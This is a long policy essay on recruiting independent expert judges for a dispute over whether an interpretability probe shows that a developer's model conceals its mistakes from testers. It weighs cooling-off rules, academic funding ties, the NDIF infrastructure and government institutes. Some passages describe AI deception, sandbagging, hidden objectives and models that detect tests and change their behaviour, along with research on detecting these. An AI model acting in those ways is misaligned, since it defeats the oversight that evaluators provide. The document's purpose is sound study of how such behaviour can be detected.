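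### What happens before people change jobs

Other professions have studied whether people treat a future employer gently, and the results point in both directions.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined credit-rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Because a high rating might simply reflect a company's good health, the study compared each analyst's rating with another agency's rating of the same company. The gap widened before the analysts left, which showed that they were inflating their future employers' ratings. The study found no evidence that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies, which counts against the idea that they were just lenient raters.

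Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Many examiners leave for the law firms that file patent applications. Those who left had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest when the firms were recruiting. The resulting patents were also of lower quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

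An appointing body that asked only about job offers would miss part of the problem, because an examiner can be lenient towards several firms in the hope that one will offer a job. An interpretability researcher has fewer possible employers and can probably name them all.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US financial law, seem to behave differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the damages recovered as a share of investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, the evidence favoured the view that lawyers who want a good private job fight hard to show their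 skill. If they were instead trying to please the firms that defend such cases, those who later joined these firms should have had weaker results. Lawyers based in Washington did show some signs of leniency.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list later jobs among several threats to an assessor's independence, and say that studies of financial auditing show such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. That claim is too strong for job prospects. The SEC study is a serious counterexample, although it can't rule out that law firms simply hire the best lawyers, who would have won their cases anyway.

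The difference probably comes from what a future employer can see and what it wants. A law firm sees an SEC lawyer argue against its side in open court and wants to hire that skill. A company gains directly from a generous credit rating, and few outsiders can tell that it is generous.

Northfield's judge could be in either position. Northfield wants to hire good interpretability researchers, and she could impress it either by finding a subtle flaw in its probe or by showing that the probe was right. If she publishes her code and results, every other developer and university can see how good her work is, which gives her a strong career reason to be careful. If only Northfield sees the full report, she has only Northfield to impress, and it would earn a great deal if she concluded that the probe's result was an artefact. Publication can't remove the temptation to reach that conclusion, but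 it probably does more to offset it than another line on a disclosure form.

### Rules about the gap between jobs

A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a company and judging it, in either order. Brundage and colleagues call for one in each direction. Financial auditing in the United States has had one since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed.

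Under the audit rule, if a member of the audit team takes a senior financial reporting job at the client, such as chief financial officer, the accounting firm can't audit that client until a year has passed. The individual is free to take the job, but the firm loses the client, so it has a good reason to keep its staff from leaving too soon. The rule doesn't cover most other jobs at the client. An equivalent rule for Northfield might cover its head of safety but not its interpretability team, where a judge would want to work.

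A one-year gap is also short. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, worked on the Enron audit at Arthur Andersen before joining Enron in 1991. A one-year gap would have ended long before Enron failed a decade later.

A less well-known US auditing rule fits the Anthropic example better. An accountant who discusses a job with an audit client has to tell her firm, which then takes her off that audit. Under another rule, people who join an audit firm from a client can't take part in an audit that covers a period when they worked for that client. Applied to AI, this second rule would bar Hewitt from evaluating GPT-4o no matter how many years had passed, but it might let him evaluate a model OpenAI trained later.

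In November 2026, OpenAI published its protocol for the four outside organisations it had invited to work with its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* puts conflict disclosures and cool-off periods under one heading. A developer can have two different reasons for requiring a cool-off period. The first is to protect its secrets. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking confidential information to rivals, and a gap before an assessor joins Google DeepMind would help protect OpenAI from that. The second is to keep the prospect of a job at OpenAI from influencing the assessor's findings, which would take a gap before she joins OpenAI itself. Only the second kind of gap helps a reader decide whether to believe the report.

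Before using one of these assessors in a later dispute, a body should therefore check which moves the gap applies to, how long it lasts, whether it covers consulting and job discussions, and who can grant an exception. If OpenAI alone can shorten the gap, it can offer an assessor a job and waive the rule that would have prevented the move.

A rule about individuals changing jobs can miss a developer buying a whole evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A purchase would have given every Goodfire researcher a new employer at once, and those with shares might have become rich. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour. Still, a cooling-off rule should treat talks about buying an evaluator like talks about hiring a judge, and suspend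 the evaluator's work on that developer until the talks end.

### The cost of a waiting period

How many judges a cooling-off rule excludes depends on how quickly people leave the developers. The earlier middle estimate was that 24 people outside the frontier developers, and about 35 inside, have both the right methods and frontier experience. Suppose four of those 35 leave for outside jobs each year and stay outside for at least two years, while the total outside remains at 24. At any time, a one-year rule would then exclude four of the 24, and a two-year rule would exclude eight. If eight people left each year, a one-year rule would exclude eight and a two-year rule 16.

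The table shows how many people could start within weeks under each rule. The narrow rules exclude only people who recently left the developer in dispute. We assume that developer accounts for a third of departures.

| Rule | Four leave each year | Eight leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| No cooling-off period | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| One year, developer in dispute only | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Two years, developer in dispute only | 4.3 | 3.7 |
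| One year, all frontier developers | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Two years, all frontier developers | 3.2 | 1.6 |

A two-year rule that covers only the developer in dispute would exclude about one of the five judges at most. Extending it to every developer could exclude three, which would make a panel impossible. But the narrow rule would allow someone who left a rival developer last month to serve. A body can handle that by allowing at most one such person on a panel, and only if they hold no shares in the rival.

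These figures are based on people leaving at a steady rate, which may not happen. If a developer closed its interpretability team and ten people left together, a two-year rule would bar all ten from judging their old employer, just when outsiders most needed people who understood its tools. The former employees could still answer written questions, but not vote.

A gap after the case is harder to price because the judge may lose income. Suppose a judge earns $300,000 a year and Northfield would pay her $800,000. Without a ban, there is a 10% chance that she would move there as soon as the case ended. A one-year ban then costs her $50,000 on average, and a two-year ban costs $100,000. If the ban covers every frontier developer and the chance of a move rises to 30%, two years cost her $300,000 on average. Few people would accept that for a two-month job, and those who did might be people no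 developer wanted to hire.

The ban may also be hard to enforce. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. The body would do better to review a judge's verdict than to restrict her next job. US credit-rating agencies already have a similar duty. When an analyst leaves for a company she rated, the agency must review her recent work on it. If a judge joined Northfield within two years, the body could publish the fact and have someone else rerun her main experiments. This would not harm the judge if her work was sound. It would also be much easier than reviewing a credit rating, because an experiment on saved weights can be rerun exactly, provided that Northfield has to keep the weights.

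### When everyone shares the same assumptions

A waiting period does not help with beliefs that the whole field holds. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had authors from Apollo, METR and the UK institute, and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The proposal for cooling-off periods by Brundage and colleagues lists six people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the evaluators that would have to follow such rules. Neither paper is improper, since experts on a subject tend to write about it together and evaluators know a lot about evaluation. But a body that picked one judge from each of these organisations would have less variety of views than the list of employers suggests.

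A panel of judges is less reliable when its members make the same mistakes. If each of five judges misreads the evidence in 20% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If half of each judge's mistakes come from an assumption that all five share, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. If all their mistakes are shared, it is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single judge.

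Nobody has measured how much interpretability researchers' mistakes overlap, so the argument has mostly rested on impressions. Celia Ford, writing for Transformer, argued that AI safety researchers built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. One reader, who runs a safety programme, agreed and complained that leading interpretability researchers at AI companies won't map the limits of their own methods. Another reader thought the criticism was out of date, since safety research now happens in companies, government institutes, start-ups, non-profits and universities with very different agendas.

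Researchers at a frontier developer have published evidence against a method they had spent years on, so the complaint about limits is at least partly wrong. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said it would give autoencoder research a lower priority.

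That doesn't settle the matter, because researchers can argue fiercely about autoencoders and still share a more basic assumption. Most interpretability researchers presumably believe that a model's activations contain concepts a person could recognise and name. If Northfield's model has nothing that corresponds to "withholding information", a panel of specialists might debate which feature represents that concept and never ask whether any does.

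The body could make shared mistakes easier to catch by giving two pairs of judges the same weights and keeping the pairs from talking to each other until both have written up their results. If the pairs disagree, the result depends on who does the analysis. Agreement is less informative because both pairs may have learned the same habits. The statistician should therefore get each judge to write down what result would change her mind before anyone runs an experiment. A judge who can't think of one is probably relying on an assumption, even if she has never taken money from a developer.

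### How far the case for mixed careers goes

Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant whose own mixed career includes work on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that qualified people will probably have crossed paths with the AI companies during their careers. The field is also small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. In a field that size, a person who changes jobs three times has a good chance of later having to judge a former employer or colleague.

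People who leave developers also bring much of the skill that a judge needs. If two-thirds of the 24 experienced outsiders learned their skills at a developer, a lifetime ban on former employees would leave eight people, one or two of whom could start within weeks. Anyone joining a developer today would also know that she could never judge one, which would discourage the moves that make independent expertise possible.

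Bloomfield's argument justifies tolerating a judge's past job at a developer, as long as she has sold her shares and isn't reviewing her own work. It doesn't justify letting her negotiate a job with a developer while she assesses it, because a pending offer, unlike a former employee's years of experience, adds nothing to her skill. The METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic could have paused the talks or stepped off the assessment. If the evaluator's knowledge was irreplaceable, METR could have kept them on to answer technical questions and left the conclusions to colleagues who weren't hoping to be hired.

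## Drawing judges from universities

The appointing body chose a university lecturer to chair Northfield's panel because she knew the methods and had no ties to the industry. Other universities are a natural place to find more people like her, because they employ many interpretability researchers and don't sell frontier models. Academics could probably judge a finding about a closed frontier model if they had access to the model and time away from their other work, since many already have most of the skill. Company money is common in their departments, but it often comes in forms that a screener can manage.

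### What university groups have found

David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston is one of the best-known academic interpretability groups. The review by Sharkey and colleagues also had authors from Harvard, MIT, King's College London and Imperial College London. Christopher Potts works on interpretability with several colleagues at Stanford. Some recent results from these groups are directly relevant to a dispute like Northfield's.

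In 2025, Nikhil Prakash, Bau and colleagues studied how a large version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, tracks what the characters in a story believe. They copied activations from one story into another and watched how the answers changed, which showed them the steps the model uses to look up who has seen what. In his published talk *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) connects this work to deception, because deceiving someone means intending to give them a false belief. If Northfield's model hides its mistakes, it presumably has to represent what the testers don't know, which a model that is only reading about passwords doesn't have to do. An academic who knew the Northeastern work could look for that difference.

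The Stanford group's AxBench, also from 2025, compared methods of pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, such as asking for the concept in the prompt. The result is still disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, points to a reply. According to its title, autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Part of Northfield's evidence comes from suppressing an autoencoder feature, so anyone who had followed this dispute would ask whether a simpler method produces the same confessions.

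### Whether academic work matches the companies' work

Some people in the field doubt that academic interpretability is good enough. One mechanistic interpretability researcher wrote on a forum, when mechanistic interpretability papers were still rare at the main conferences, that they had seldom found academic work interesting or useful. They blamed incentives. Working out what happens inside a model is slow and hard to score on a benchmark, so it is hard to publish, and a responsible supervisor may steer students away from it. Many academics also judged an explanation by whether people found it helpful, which doesn't show that it is true. The researcher admitted that they hadn't read widely, that the academic work might be great, and that they might just be a chauvinist.

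In another forum discussion, someone claimed that a few people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. A defender of universities replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used ways of explaining a model's predictions. That is true, but it wouldn't help much at Northfield, because both methods estimate which parts of an input affected the output without examining activations.

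AxBench is a better reply to the sceptics, because it found a weakness in a tool that company teams had spent years developing. The complaint about publishing looks out of date now that interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main conferences. The sceptics have a stronger point about which models academics study. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and computing costs were part of the reason.

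The current disagreement is more about which problems to choose. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls on researchers in industry and academia to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure their progress on test tasks. Bau replied with the story of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point his telescope at Jupiter. He sees a place for building a "lie detector" for AI, but doesn't think it is the most important part of the field.

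A judge has to find out whether somebody else's explanation is right, rather than invent anything. The Northeastern group does this kind of checking whenever it changes an activation to test one of its own explanations. Its work is therefore relevant to Northfield's dispute over whether a lie detector works, even though the pragmatic approach sounds like better preparation. A body choosing academics should care less about which problems they prefer than about whether they have ever tried hard to disprove another team's result.

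Academics can also be more sceptical of interpretability than the people who rely on it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against most of its critics but concedes that it has not yet come close to making AI safer. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams testing its behaviour, and use analyses of activations to support them. Northfield's interpretability team might find such a judge unsympathetic, but he would be unlikely to accept a probe score without checking what the model had done.

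### How the National Deep Inference Fabric works

Academics used to have trouble studying even the largest open-weight models. One version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is far more than one graphics chip can hold, so a researcher needs many chips and the engineering skill to make them work together. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau leads at Northeastern, provides both, so researchers don't each have to build their own setup.

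Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a simple example in which a researcher wants to feed Llama the words "The truth is the", set three of its neurons to a high value and see how it continues. She writes a few lines of ordinary Python code. Instead of running them on her computer, a program called NNsight turns them into an "intervention graph", which records each operation and where it connects to the model's calculation. NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF in a text format.

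NDIF's servers already have the model loaded. They run it on her text, pause at the points she chose, carry out her operations, and then continue. They send back only the values she marked for saving. In this case she saves the output, which the three neurons have changed from "truth" to "lie".

An operation in the graph can read a value from the model, which is enough to train a probe, or write one into it, which is necessary to suppress a feature. The only restriction is that she can't use a value she has read to change an earlier step that produced it, because the calculation would never finish. She can also calculate her results on NDIF's servers, so she doesn't have to download millions of activations to get one average.

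A researcher's changes on NDIF last only for her own run, so many researchers can safely share one copy of the model. Garçon, a similar tool that Anthropic built for its own staff, lets researchers run any code they like, so each needs a separate copy. Sharing also saves time. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF ran a standard experiment faster than a researcher's own cluster did for models with three billion parameters or more.

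The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for the project. It had committed $6.2 million of that by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, and the award runs until April 2028. Public money therefore pays for most of the project, but Coefficient Giving also supported several of the people who built it, including Bau, which gives them an indirect tie to Anthropic. If the same donor held Northfield shares, the strict screening rule would probably exclude them from Northfield's panel, whereas the graded rule would count this as a small tie.

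NDIF is in service and free to use. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts computing access to people with a US affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can run the software on their own machines. The largest models available are the 405-billion-parameter Llama and, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the 671-billion-parameter R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NDIF labels both "warm" and two smaller Llama models "hot", so researchers presumably have to wait for the larger ones to load. Meta released this Llama in July 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so both are well behind the best closed models of late 2026.

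### From an open-weight model to Northfield's

NDIF gives no access to closed models such as Claude or GPT, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the same system without giving up their weights. Bau's *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024) describes how a neutral organisation would host the closed model and limit how much data anyone could download. Outsiders could then run experiments on the model, but stealing it would take so long that the host would notice.

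This might work. If Northfield's model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, its weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. A judge limited to one gigabyte a day would need about five and a half years to copy them. For her own work, she might want one list of 10,000 activations from each of 10,000 transcripts, or 0.2 gigabytes in total. She could download that in an afternoon without exceeding the limit.

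Some problems would remain if Northfield hosted the model itself. It could see each experiment as she ran it, and she would have to trust that the servers were running the disputed model. She could check this by repeating some of the original safety tests and comparing the answers with the recorded ones. A neutral host would reduce both problems, but a company that guards its weights closely may refuse to send them to one.

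Once she has access, the general skills she learned on open-weight models, such as writing control tests, will still be useful because they don't depend on who owns the weights. Her knowledge of particular models will transfer less well. A feature she has studied in Llama has no fixed counterpart in Northfield's model. She may know how often a concealment probe raises false alarms on Llama, but she will have to measure the rate again on Northfield's model. Weaker models may also give her little experience of a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response. If Northfield's model does this, her control tests could fail for a reason she hasn't seen before.

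An appointing body could test academics with a practice case. Bau cites a 2025 study in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the weights or training data. For its own test, the body could train one open-weight model to hide its mistakes and another to write about secrets without hiding anything. A candidate who couldn't tell them apart shouldn't judge Northfield's model. Successful candidates would still need help with Northfield's tools, which the former employee on the panel can provide in writing.

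### Who pays for academic AI research

In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry had come to dominate AI research. According to Eastwood's *Study*, a summary for MIT's business school, companies produced 96% of the largest models and 91% of the leading benchmarks. About 70% of people with a PhD in AI went to work in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave $1.5 billion for academic AI research, as much as Google spent on DeepMind in 2019.

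Companies still have that lead. They produced over 90% of the notable models released in 2025, according to the United Nations University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field. But they don't seem to fund most AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded 51% of the papers, and 39% acknowledged no funding.

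These figures stop before ChatGPT changed the field, and they leave out NeurIPS, which wasn't in the database. They are also minimums, because some researchers don't acknowledge free computing or a prize. Even so, they suggest that a typical academic paper doesn't depend on company money. Industry's dominance limits judges' access more than their independence, since companies own the models that judges most need to examine.

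Professors' careers seem less independent of technology companies than their papers do. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched for the funding sources of 267 computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 faculty they could classify, 77 (52%) had received an award or grant directly from a large technology company. When they also counted student funding and past jobs, the share rose to 84% of the 148 faculty they could classify.

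Of the 135 professors who worked on AI, 48 had received direct funding from companies, 35 hadn't, and the status of the other 52 was unknown. The 48 are 58% of the known cases. The share of all 135 would be 36% if none of the 52 had received such funding, and 74% if all of them had.

Many of these ties wouldn't disqualify anyone from Northfield's panel. The study counted any award at any point in a career, so a small prize in 2005 has the same weight as a large grant in 2019. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them. They worry that people who need company money may choose questions that companies like, without anyone asking them to, but they don't accuse the professors of dishonesty. This is less of a worry for a judge because she doesn't choose the question, though the same pressure could affect her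 choice of controls.

In interpretability, the companies' money comes in several forms. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for safety research, including interpretability, along with one-year fellowships worth $150,000 for graduate students. Martin Wattenberg, one of the review's authors, and his Harvard colleague Fernanda Viégas have both combined professorships with research jobs at Google. Some ties involve little or no money. Potts wrote his essay for a meeting of academic and company researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. He was willing to tell his hosts that their field lacked a success story in safety.

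A screener should give these ties different weight. A joint appointment is a job, so a professor who has one at Google shouldn't vote on a Gemini model or a rival company's model. A student's fellowship that ended three years ago matters much less, and attending a meeting hardly matters.

Company money may most affect the people who do the experiments. Professors often leave the daily work to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so these researchers are likely to have the most recent practice with probes and autoencoders. They are also about to look for jobs, mostly in industry if the 70% figure still holds. Marks, for example, co-wrote the NDIF paper and now works at Anthropic. If a professor joins the panel and brings a student to run the code, the body needs to screen the student too.

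### Finding a professor in October

Northfield's dispute needs an answer within weeks, and a judge may have to work on it full time for two months. Many US universities let professors spend about one day a week on outside work. At that rate, two months of full-time work would take about ten months. A professor might be free in the summer, but if the dispute starts in October, she will be teaching until December.

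Academic publishing and funding are slower still. A researcher who submits a paper to NeurIPS in May learns in September whether it was accepted and presents it in December. Applying for a grant often takes six months or more, and the money then lasts for several years (four, in the case of NDIF's award). If someone applied for a grant only when a dispute arose, the money would arrive after Northfield wanted to release its model, so the body would need its own funds in advance.

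The body could pay academics a retainer, as with other judges, but much of the money should go to their departments. A professor can't stop teaching just because she is paid more, but she can leave in the middle of a term if her department has already hired someone who can take over her course at two weeks' notice. For postdoctoral researchers, the body could pay for two-year university posts that reserve half their time for disputes. They could spend the other half working on open-weight models, which would keep them in practice.

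A standing roster of screened people would save more time, and its size depends on how available they are. If each academic has a 20% chance of being free, the body needs a roster of 25 to have at least a 90% chance that three can start immediately. If retainers and replacement teaching raise each person's chance to 40%, it needs only 12. Both figures are optimistic because they treat each person's availability as independent, and academics tend to be busy in the same weeks. If the body recruited only from US computer science departments, for example, all 12 people might be writing papers for the same deadline. Including some people from countries with different term dates, and some who don't submit to the same conferences, would help.

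University lawyers could still delay a case for longer than the case itself should take. Many universities resist contracts that restrict publication, while Northfield will insist on protecting its secrets. The body should therefore agree on a standard contract with each university when an academic joins the roster. The contract should let her publish her verdict and reasons, and let Northfield remove only specific confidential details. Students should know before they start which parts of the work they can include in a thesis.

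The contract should also cover her legal costs, and any damages, if Northfield sues her over an honest verdict. Northfield may never sue, but a professor without this protection could lose her savings over a disagreement about a probe. The protection shouldn't extend to deliberate leaks. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that academics usually need a company's permission to study its protected systems, which exposes them to a conflict of interest before they begin. They think legislation could force companies to open those systems to academics who have no ties to the companies. Without such a law, Northfield could still refuse access to everyone on the roster.

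## Drawing judges from government institutes

If Northfield turned away every professor on the roster, the appointing body could ask a government for judges instead. Government researchers earn public salaries, so few have the fees, credits or grants that complicate screening. A government can also pass a law that forces Northfield to open its model to them. But ministers can pressure their own staff, and most governments haven't passed such a law. The UK, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that could plausibly help. The British body has some of the right people but no power to demand access. The EU's has that power but few specialists, and the American one currently lacks both the specialists and the power.

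### White-box work at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, who came from British intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies. A small group works on model internals.

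That group first called itself the White Box Control team. *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results from the team's work on sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. White-box methods suit this problem because a sandbagging model can give the same answers as a weaker model, and only its activations might reveal the difference.

AISI researchers later tested their methods against opponents. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group trained several models, some of which hid their abilities, and another group tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Reading activations looked more promising than reading outputs alone, but the first group could still make the results misleading. This should encourage a body looking for judges, because the exercise closely resembles the practice case suggested for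 academics, and AISI's researchers published a result that made their own tools look weak. AISI's Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom also made a later study easy to check by releasing its code, data and trained models.

The group is now called Model Transparency. The AI Security Institute's job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency*, lists probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) as ways to find misalignment that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Northfield's interpretability team used probes and sparse autoencoders.

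The advert describes experiments on open-weight models. For closed models, it mentions access to reasoning traces from several developers. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it answers. Developers often hide the full version from customers, so AISI has more access than customers do, but this isn't white-box access. AISI's published alignment tests of Claude models also looked at behaviour. There is no public record of AISI examining the activations of a frontier developer's closed model, though it may have done so privately. Its interpretability researchers are therefore in much the same position as academics who know Llama well, except that their colleagues regularly test unreleased models and know how the developers work.

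### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays other people to do this kind of research, through a grant fund called the Alignment Project. Some of the fund's questions are close to Northfield's dispute, such as whether a group of lie detectors can outperform a single probe, and whether training a model to keep secrets makes white-box methods work better on it. A grantee who had spent two years on either question would be a strong candidate.

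Developers help pay for the fund. Anthropic was among the backers when the fund started with £15 million in July 2025. OpenAI later promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of a total that had reached roughly £27 million. The money goes to outside researchers, not to AISI's staff. But if the fund spread OpenAI's money evenly, a £500,000 grant would include about £100,000 from OpenAI, and a screener would have to consider that before the grantee judged an OpenAI model. The strict rule from Northfield's screening would exclude the grantee. The graded rule would probably let her vote, because OpenAI can't easily take back its share of a grant that AISI has already awarded.

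The arrangement is more awkward for AISI itself, because it asks OpenAI to support its fund and also tests OpenAI's models, which gives it an extra reason to stay on good terms with the company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, advise AISI against becoming a research funder, but for a different reason. They worry that it would overstretch the technical staff.

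### Seventeen days without early access

AISI can test unreleased models only because developers let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute can't legally compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration reversed its request in October, and AISI got its early access back after 17 days.

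Anthropic had already kept its latest Mythos model from AISI without giving a reason. Earlier in the year, the US government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its newest models to any foreign national. Another order like that could immediately end a British judge's work on an American model, even if the developer were willing to let her continue.

Seventeen days would be more than a quarter of a two-month case. Northfield could wait, or decide it had done enough and release the model. A panel with at least one American member would be safer, since she could probably keep running experiments while her colleagues argued with their governments.

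Access has since recovered. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, and on 1 December it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models solved a simulated attack on a company's network that had taken AISI five months to build. They ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI therefore had access that ordinary customers don't get, and it could publish its findings.

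It is less clear how a developer would react if an institute concluded that its model deceives testers. News Times reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and the developers have kept cooperating. But a company can often fix a gap in its safeguards and release the model a little later, while a finding of deception might stop the release altogether. AISI has never publicly made such a finding, so whether it would keep its access afterwards is untested.

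The British government has its own interests too. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the UK as an "honest broker" on AI and wants AISI to play a leading role in regulation and safety. The government also hopes to build a domestic industry of firms that test and certify AI, worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 on its own estimate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help these firms become trusted suppliers, partly by setting requirements for government contracts. This would make AISI a less credible judge of any dispute involving a firm it had promoted, even if it is good industrial policy.

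### The American centre

The US government's testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's leadership has been even less stable. In April 2026 its new director lost his job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

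*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes the centre as tiny and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The think tank IFP puts it at $15 million. The centre's current headcount isn't public, but $10 million would cover only about 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, even if all of it went on staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

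Even if the centre had more money, its mission would be a problem for a judge. In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, which included spreading AI through the US economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, but not interpretability. NIST also expects the centre to help ensure US dominance of international standards. A verdict of concealment would keep an American model off the market, and the staff delivering it would work for a body whose job includes helping such models succeed.

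The centre may also be unable to publish a verdict. In June 2026, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). The AP story, from November, reports the halt as fact. The halt may not be total, because the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June. But if it mainly covers American models, it affects those most likely to need a judge.

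The administration also planned in October to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made this necessary. Some people think the change could bring the centre more prominence and money. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a longer version of the AP story, quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry, though none of them cites a finding that has been changed. Even so, a body appointing judges shouldn't have to wonder whether the White House saw a judge's draft first.

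The centre seems to have access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release, and it has a role in the administration's current framework for testing before deployment. US agencies were supposed to see new models during the 17 days when AISI had to wait. But the centre has published no interpretability work of its own. A recent project with Scale AI produced 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Those questions can test what a model knows, but they don't help determine what a probe has detected.

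### DARPA and the national laboratories

Other parts of the US government could contribute more to interpretability. The White House called for an interpretability research programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with the centre and the National Science Foundation. DARPA mostly pays universities and companies to do research and has few researchers of its own, so it could enlarge the field over several years but couldn't send three judges to Northfield in October.

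The national laboratories, which work mainly for the Department of Energy, have thousands of scientists with security clearances and some of the world's largest computers. Few of those scientists specialize in interpretability, so the laboratories would be more useful as hosts for judges than as a source of them. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A company that won't send its weights to a university might send them to a laboratory that already protects nuclear secrets. A judge could then run experiments there without the company watching each one.

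A laboratory would still need the company's permission to let a judge read activations, because an agreement to use a model doesn't automatically include that. Foreign judges might also have trouble getting in.

### The EU's panel of sixty

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

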